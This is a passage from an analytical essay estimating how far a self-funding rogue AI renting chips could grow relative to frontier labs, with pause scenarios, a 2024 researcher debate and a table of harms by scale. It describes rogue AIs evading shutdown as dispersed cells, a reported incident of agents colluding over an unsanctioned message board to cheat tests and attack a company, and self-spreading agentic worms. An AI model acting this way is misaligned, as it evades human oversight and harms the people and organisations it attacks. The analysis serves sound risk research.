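| 20% surcharge | Never | Never | 1,700 chips |
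| Pause, open markets | 2.4 years | 3.0 years | 20,000 chips |
| Pause, 20% surcharge | 9 years | 35 years | 1,700 chips |

The 35% rise in H100 rents during 2026 was larger than either surcharge in the table. At the new price, an actor whose earnings stayed at $2,570 would have shrunk by about 5% a month, not counting seizures. But its earnings might also have risen, because rents tend to go up when the work chips do is worth more.

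If a rogue AI's losses don't rise with its size, a pause helps it more than anything else in the table. It would still have to pay about $35 billion a year to rent 1,475,000 chips, so three years is a very optimistic estimate for the AI. If its losses do rise with size, the pause doesn't raise its ceiling and only keeps the frontier's lead at 74-fold instead of letting it grow.

A count of chips leaves out other effects of a real pause. The actor's copied model would stop falling behind, since nobody would be releasing anything better. But the actor would no longer get newer open models or published methods, and would have to do its own research with whatever chips it could spare.

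### The 2024 exchange about scale

AI safety researchers argued about much of this in 2024, under Segerie's post. They use "autonomous replication and adaptation" to describe an AI that can gain resources, copy itself to new machines and adjust to obstacles. Segerie thought such an AI might become impossible to remove even if its numbers levelled off.

In the opening reply to the post, AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that rogue agents would have to keep improving as fast as the leading companies to stay relevant, with far less computing power and while people tried to shut them down. If they grew large enough to spend serious money, they would also have to fool the police. Ngo thought superintelligent systems could manage all this, but that the danger was overrated for systems around human level or slightly above. Later in the thread, Ngo called the disadvantage in computing power huge and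 added that rogue agents would be easier to detect the more work they did, which is the case where losses rise with size.

Hjalmar Wijk, a METR researcher, made the other main contribution on scale, in comments collected in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*. Wijk agreed that it would be surprising if rogue agents could compete with lawful actors that had many more GPUs, unless a slowdown or something similar held those actors back. Wijk was not predicting that rogue agents would get 5% of the world's GPUs, and expected their position to worsen as companies handled newer chips more carefully. But Wijk thought it might be quite hard to shut all of them down, even with a concerted effort, if they worked as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security.

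Five per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 was about 785,000 H100-equivalents. The actor in this case has 1,000, so it could grow several hundredfold without contradicting Wijk. Ngo and Wijk disagree very little about size. Ngo is mainly asking whether rogue agents can keep up, and Wijk is mainly asking whether anybody can get rid of them. Both can be right about an actor that stalls at 20,000 chips for years.

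They differ more over a slowdown. Ngo argued that a world able to pause AI development could also easily throttle rogue agents. Another participant replied that cutting them off completely might be considerably harder than slowing down the companies. The table's two rows for a pause reflect this disagreement. Ngo's argument is fairly strong for large rogue AIs, since the records that governments would need to enforce a pause would also reveal large illicit clusters. It is weaker for a rogue AI with a few hundred chips, because governments would have no reason to count so few chips when enforcing a pause on frontier training.

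Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Wijk that an AI too weak to survive on its own might still do serious harm with the access its developer gives it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk's team, describes an incident closer to that worry than to a rogue AI building up its own hardware. During a security test at OpenAI in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. They found one another and worked together without having to rent any chips. The incident doesn't show how fast agents that must cover their own costs would grow, and neither Ngo nor Wijk seems to have published a revised estimate of how large a rogue AI could get.

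### Which harms need frontier scale

A stalled rogue AI can still do damage. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, 1,000 H100s produce 86 billion tokens a day. That is about as much as 860,000 people would say if they talked for eight hours without a break. Much of it might be useless, but fraud and extortion need only a small fraction of it to work.

| Harm | What success mostly depends on | Needs frontier scale? |
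|---|---|---|
| Fraud and extortion against ordinary people and firms | A fixed level of skill and many copies | No |
| Spreading through badly secured machines | A fixed level of skill and many weak targets | No |
| Sabotage inside an AI company | Access to the company's systems | No, because the company supplies the hardware |
| Repeated break-ins at well-defended organisations | Being better than the defenders' current models | Usually |
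| Training a model stronger than the frontier | Computing power and methods | Yes |
| Controlling a large share of the world's computing power | Size itself | Yes |

One 2026 experiment is relevant to the second row. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a forum post about the research, reports that agents running on small open-weight models spread, on average, to a little over 60% of a test network in seven days. Commenters noted that the researchers had given almost every machine a weakness and that nobody was defending the network, so the 60% doesn't apply to the internet. One commenter estimated an 80% chance that such a worm would appear in the wild by the end of 2027, but expected it to hit the least secure networks and perhaps do not much more damage than conventional attacks.

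That seems a reasonable guess for the first such worms. The damage could be worse if someone gave one a destructive goal, or if it reached a hospital that had put off its security updates. Neither depends on the size of the frontier. Better defences can move a harm from the top half of the table to the bottom, because a target that a frontier model has checked and repaired is no longer easy. But the owner has to install the repairs, and many owners are slow to do so.

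### Mistakes analysts often make

Using old frontier figures is the easiest mistake to fix. The record doubles every seven months, so a year-old figure for the largest site is too low by a factor of about 3.3. Even recent figures change. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, put Colossus 2 second, with 946 MW for its computing equipment. Epoch AI's later figure of 1,246 MW puts it first. Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. An error of that size changes the 5.3-year catch-up time by only about three months, so an analyst should spend more effort on the growth rates.

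The gap also depends on whether the actor is compared with a training run, a site or a company. A site isn't necessarily devoted to one training run, and a company may have several sites. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's entire fleet at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The same 1,000-chip actor would need 106 times as many chips for a run the size of Grok 4's, 1,475 times as many to match the largest site and 1,700 times as many to match OpenAI.

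Analysts also tend to leave out the other actors who could help or hinder a rogue AI. It may have human accomplices or the protection of a state, and it can use models and methods that other people publish. A hundred rogue AIs with 1,000 chips each would together have about enough for a Grok 4-sized run, if they could find one another, agree on a goal and link their machines. But they would also compete for the same weak servers and stolen money, and defenders would learn from each one they caught how to find the rest. Most AI chips belong to someone other than the frontier companies, so a rogue AI has more places to look for hardware and defenders have more places to watch.

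The last mistake is to confuse relative with absolute capability. If the actor grows threefold a year while the frontier grows fivefold, it falls from 1/1,475 of the frontier site's size to about 1/6,800 in three years. But its own stock rises from 1,000 chips to 27,000, and the model it copies also improves. An analyst who tracked only the ratio would report that the threat had shrunk by almost four-fifths, even though a hospital with the same unpatched servers would face an attacker with 27 times as many chips.
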